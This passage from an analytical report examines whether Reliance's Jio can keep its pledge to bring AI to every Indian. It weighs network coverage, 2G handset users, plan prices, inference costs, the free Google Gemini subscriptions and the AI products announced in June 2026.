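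Adapting an existing model is cheaper and much faster than training a new one. Reliance and Meta said that Llama would let them offer strong models "at a fraction of the cost", but did not say what they were comparing it with. The claim is plausible because Meta has already paid for the original training. Foreign developers have also made their models more efficient at processing Indian languages. OpenAI said in May 2024 that GPT-4o needed 2.9 times fewer tokens than its predecessor for a sample of Hindi.

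Evidence from 2024 favoured large general models over small local ones on quality. *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 models on exam questions in 11 Indian languages. GPT-4o scored highest, at a little over 70 per cent. Models adapted to a particular Indian language scored only slightly better than guessing, and worse than open multilingual models. Most of the adapted models were small and built on older foreign ones, so the result does not show that a well-funded Indian effort would fail, but it does suggest that Reliance would have needed to spend heavily to beat the models it could get from its partners.

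Ambani said he wanted Jio Platforms to lead in developing India-specific models, but on the public record Sarvam has a much better claim to that lead. Reliance may well have been right to adapt a partner's model, since that is the more sensible choice for a business that wants to sell useful services soon.

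## AI to everyone, everywhere

Judging Ambani's third pledge requires a definition of access to AI. People need a network signal and a device that can run the service, and the service must be affordable and available in a language they speak. Even when all four conditions are met, a person may never use it.

| Part of access | A possible measure | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of people with a 4G or 5G signal | Jio 5G in about 8,000 cities and towns; gaps in remote villages, islands and border areas |
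| Device | People still using 2G phones | More than 200 million in August 2024 |
| Price | Cheapest plan that includes the AI service, against average spending | 349 rupees for 28 days, against 214 rupees a month |
| Language | Share of people whose mother tongue the service handles well | 22 planned languages, the mother tongues of about 97 per cent of Indians |
| Use | People who use the service each month | Hundreds of millions eligible for Google's Gemini; number of users not given |

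The figures for 5G coverage and average spending come from Jio Platforms' *Jio Factsheet 2026* (2026), which also reports 524 million subscribers in March 2026, 268 million of them on 5G. In Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM* (2026), Jio's management acknowledged the gaps in coverage, which it hopes to fill by satellite.

A fair reading of "AI to everyone, everywhere" is that any Indian who wants to use AI can do so on a cheap phone, in their own language, at a price they can afford. "Everyone" can't sensibly include infants or people who don't want AI. Reliance could meet this standard without building the model itself.

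### The broadband precedent

Ambani's main argument for believing the pledge was that Jio had promised everyone broadband in 2016 and delivered it. Jio's new network carried only 4G and sent calls as data, so the company had no older equipment to maintain. It gave away calls and data for almost seven months and then charged very little. Rivals had to cut their prices, and the average price of a gigabyte in India fell from more than 200 rupees in 2015 to under 20 in 2017. Jio also sold cheap 4G handsets, starting in 2017 with the JioPhone, which required a refundable deposit of 1,500 rupees. By August 2024, Indian data cost a quarter of the world average, according to Reliance Industries.

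But in the same 2023 speech, Ambani said that 250 million Indians still used 2G feature phones. That was about 18 per cent of the population, seven years after Jio's launch. Jio has never run a 2G network, so these people were other companies' customers, and most of them probably lived within reach of Jio's signal. Jio had made broadband widely available at low prices, but a large minority still weren't using it.

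A year later Ambani put the number of 2G users at "over 200 million". If the number kept falling by 50 million a year, it would reach zero in about 2028, though both figures are too round to support a reliable forecast. He also said that nearly half of the 2G customers who replaced their phones chose JioBharat, a basic 4G handset that Jio sold for less than a 2G phone. People still on 2G can't use an AI service that needs broadband, so Reliance can hardly keep the third pledge before the broadband pledge.

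### Whether AI can become as cheap as data

Once Jio has put up a mobile tower, carrying another gigabyte costs almost nothing until the tower is full. AI chips are similar, since an idle chip costs nearly as much to own as a busy one. Unlike gigabytes, though, AI requests vary widely in the work they require. A short answer takes a fraction of a second of computing, while a video, or an agent working through a long task, can take hundreds of times as much.

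Providing short AI answers to everyone in India looks affordable. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, including cooling and idle machines. If each of 1.42 billion Indians made ten such requests a day, the average load would be about 142 MW, a little more than the first phase at Jamnagar. Twice that capacity might cover the busy hours. Data centres with AI chips cost $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so the equipment would cost $10 billion to $17 billion. Spread over five years, that is 11 to 19 rupees per person per month, plus less than a rupee for electricity.

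This estimate leaves out staff and the cost of the model, and Jio may find Google's efficiency hard to match. But 19 rupees is under a tenth of what Jio earns from its average customer each month, so a basic text assistant could plausibly follow the economics of mobile data. That amount would not cover heavy use of video or agents, so Jio would have to ration those or charge for them.

In 2024 Ambani set a goal of "the world's lowest AI inferencing cost". He gave no unit for comparison, such as the price per million tokens for a named model. Without one, the goal means little, because a small, weak model is always cheap to run. Access depends on the price customers pay, which is different from Reliance's own cost.

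By June 2026 Reliance was promising to make AI "dramatically more affordable for every Indian by the end of this decade". This is the first deadline it has set for anything close to the third pledge, but the new wording drops the earlier comparison with the rest of the world.

### "On track" in 2024

Ambani told shareholders in August 2024 that Reliance was "on track", and used a new slogan, "AI Everywhere For Everyone". He also described the original promise slightly differently, as one to bring "the benefits of AI" to every Indian. This version is easier to satisfy because people can benefit from AI without ever using it, as when a Jio customer's calls drop less often because software manages the network.

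Only one of the consumer products in that speech was clearly in use: Hello Jio, the voice assistant on Jio's television set-top box. Jio had recently added generative AI to it so that people could search for films in ordinary language. Jio had nearly 30 million home broadband and television customers at the time, a rough upper limit on how many could have used the feature.

A second product, JioPhonecall AI, would record, transcribe, summarise and translate phone calls. A customer would add a special number to the call and press #1 to start recording. Akash Ambani said Jio was still developing it, and there is no sign that it reached general release by the end of the year.

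The third was the Jio AI-Cloud Welcome Offer of up to 100 GB of free online storage, which Mukesh Ambani planned to launch from Diwali, at the end of October. TelecomTalk's *Reliance Jio Starts Offering 50GB JioAICloud Storage with Prepaid and Postpaid Plans* quotes Jio's results for July to September 2024, which say the offer was "introduced during the quarter". The quarter ended before Diwali, so "introduced" probably meant "announced". TelecomTalk also reported that Jio rolled the storage out to selected users and then bundled 50 GB with prepaid plans from 299 rupees. Some customers may have had the storage by December 2024, but Reliance does not appear to have published user numbers for it that year.

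Ambani had an argument for counting storage as AI. He wanted both the AI and the customer's data in the cloud, with the phone doing very little, so that even the cheapest handset could offer personal services. Storage was the "first step". This makes sense for an assistant that searches a family's photographs or documents. It makes much less sense for the uses he spent most time on, because a farmer can ask about a crop disease, or a student about algebra, without having stored anything.

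People who use JioAICloud only to back up photographs get free storage, which is useful, but other companies offered that long before generative AI. A reasonable count would include only people who use its AI features. Without that count, the storage offer is weak evidence that Reliance was "on track". Ambani may have meant only that preparations were going well, and there were no milestones for 2024 that could have disproved his claim.

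### Free Gemini subscriptions

A year later, Jio's customers got a much more capable product from Google. In *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*, Google vice-presidents Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025) announced on 30 October that people on Jio's Unlimited 5G plans would get Google AI Pro for 18 months at no extra cost. The offer opened first to customers aged 18 to 25. Hyderabad News Hunt's *Reliance Jio offers free Gemini AI Pro plan to all 5G users* reports that Jio later extended it to older customers.

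The subscription includes Google's strongest Gemini models, image and video generation, and two terabytes of storage, at least 20 times what Jio had offered through its own AI-Cloud. Customers claim the subscription through the MyJio app and keep it only while they stay on a qualifying plan, which costs 349 rupees or more, according to Outlook Business' *Reliance Ties Up with Google to Offer Gemini Pro Plan Free*.

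That condition excludes many people. After the 18 per cent sales tax, a 349-rupee plan lasting 28 days brings Jio about 320 rupees a month, about 50 per cent more than its average of 214 rupees per customer. The customer also needs a 5G phone. Jio Platforms' *Draft Abridged Prospectus* says that about 41 per cent of India's mobile broadband customers, across all operators, had moved to 5G by the end of 2025. If all of Jio's 268 million 5G customers qualified, they would be about 18 per cent of the 1.5 billion Indians whom Ambani says Reliance serves.

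Nobody outside the companies knows how many Jio users accepted the free subscription. At the 2026 AGM, Akash Ambani said it was "already accessible free of cost" to hundreds of millions of Jio users, but that number includes customers who have never opened the MyJio app to claim it.

Most of the people who did accept could already use AI. Gemini has a free version for anyone with a suitable phone and a connection, and Woodward and Ben-Yair described the benefit as "higher access" and "higher limits". Jio's rival Airtel had also offered its customers in India a free year of Perplexity, an AI search service, and OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free there for a year. Jio's offer therefore gave a better service to people who were fairly well connected, and probably brought AI to few who could not use it before.

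Whether a temporary subscription counts toward this pledge shouldn't depend on whether a foreign company made the model. Ambani promised AI to everyone, and a student who gets a clear explanation of a chemistry problem is no worse off because Google trained the model. The broadband promise worked the same way. Indians still had broadband even though Samsung, a Korean company, supplied Jio's 4G network equipment and they used their cheap data largely for WhatsApp and YouTube.

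The time limit is a more serious problem, because the first subscriptions run out around the end of April 2027. Xiaomi's *Jio Benefits*, a page for buyers of its phones, values the plan at about 1,950 rupees a month, nine times Jio's average revenue per customer. Google has since introduced a cheaper plan in India at 399 rupees, but that is still nearly twice the average. Most users would presumably return to the free version, so they would still have AI, but they would have had that without Jio.

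Tarun Pathak, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the BBC in November 2025 that the plan behind these giveaways was to get Indians hooked on generative AI before asking them to pay. Jio did much the same with data in 2016, and customers benefited greatly because prices after the free months were far below the old ones. By 2024, with fewer competitors left, Jio was able to raise its main tariffs by 12 to 25 per cent. Akash Ambani told shareholders in 2026 that "AI-bundled services" would help Jio's revenue per user "grow significantly". Jio can achieve this by persuading customers to buy better plans, without raising the price of a basic service, but he didn't say that a basic AI service would stay cheap.

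Prasanto K Roy, a technology writer in Delhi, was more concerned with data. He told the BBC that most users had always been willing to give up their data for something free or convenient, and that regulation would have to increase. By default, Google can use conversations in the consumer version of Gemini to improve its products, but users can turn this off. India issued the detailed rules under its data protection law in November 2025 but gave companies 18 months to meet most of them, so the main protections will start to apply in about May 2027, just after the first free subscriptions end.

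Mukesh Ambani said in June 2026 that India "should not be a mere consumer of AI created elsewhere", but Reliance presented the Google offer as a success at the same meeting. Google owns 7.73 per cent of Jio Platforms, which gives it some reason to keep Jio's customers happy, but it still decides what the model can do and what happens when the free period ends. Jio could find another supplier more easily than its customers could leave, because they would have 18 months of conversations and files stored with Google.

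### The products announced in June 2026

Mukesh Ambani repeated the pledge almost word for word at the 2026 AGM, with "Reliance Intelligence" in place of "Jio" as the company making it. Akash Ambani then listed the services meant to fulfil it. JioBharatIQ would be a general assistant, and others would cover health, education, farming and small shops.

He described all five in the future tense. Business Today's *Reliance launches JioBharatIQ to democratise AI in 22 local languages* (2026) says, despite its headline, that the assistant "will support" those languages. The name AI Vyapar (*vyapar* is Hindi for business), used for the shop service, had already appeared in the August 2024 speech, also with a list of things it would do. In 2024 it may have been only a name for an idea. Public evidence is lacking that any of the five has since opened to customers.

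Some of the changes to Jio's existing products are also still to come. MyJio "will now evolve" into a personal assistant that can find a roaming plan or activate a new phone, according to Outlook Business' *Reliance brings AI to calls, homes and apps*. Jio also showed TeleFrame, a home system with AI agents for tasks such as shopping and entertainment. JioHotstar, the group's streaming service, had already launched a search tool that runs on ChatGPT and lets viewers look for something to watch by talking. Reliance Industries reported that JioHotstar averaged 451 million monthly users in the year to March 2026, but that figure is for the whole service, not the search tool.

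Jio Call Agent is the product best suited to the pledge. A customer says "Hey Jio" during an ordinary phone call and the agent joins in. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Reliance Jio Introduces Native AI Voice Agent To Phone Calls* that it can transcribe up to ten speakers, send everyone a summary, or book a cab. Much of this repeats JioPhonecall AI from 2024, but the new agent doesn't require a special number. Jio says the agent will need no app and will work in every Indian language. If so, people with a 999-rupee JioBharat handset and people who can't read could use it. Neither group gets much from a Gemini subscription.

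The agent would also be demanding to run. Jio carries 20 billion minutes of calls a day, so if customers used the agent for 1 per cent of them, it would have to process 200 million minutes of speech daily. Akash Ambani said Jio would launch it "later this year" for more than 500 million customers, and did not mention a charge. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, it is unclear whether the rollout has begun.
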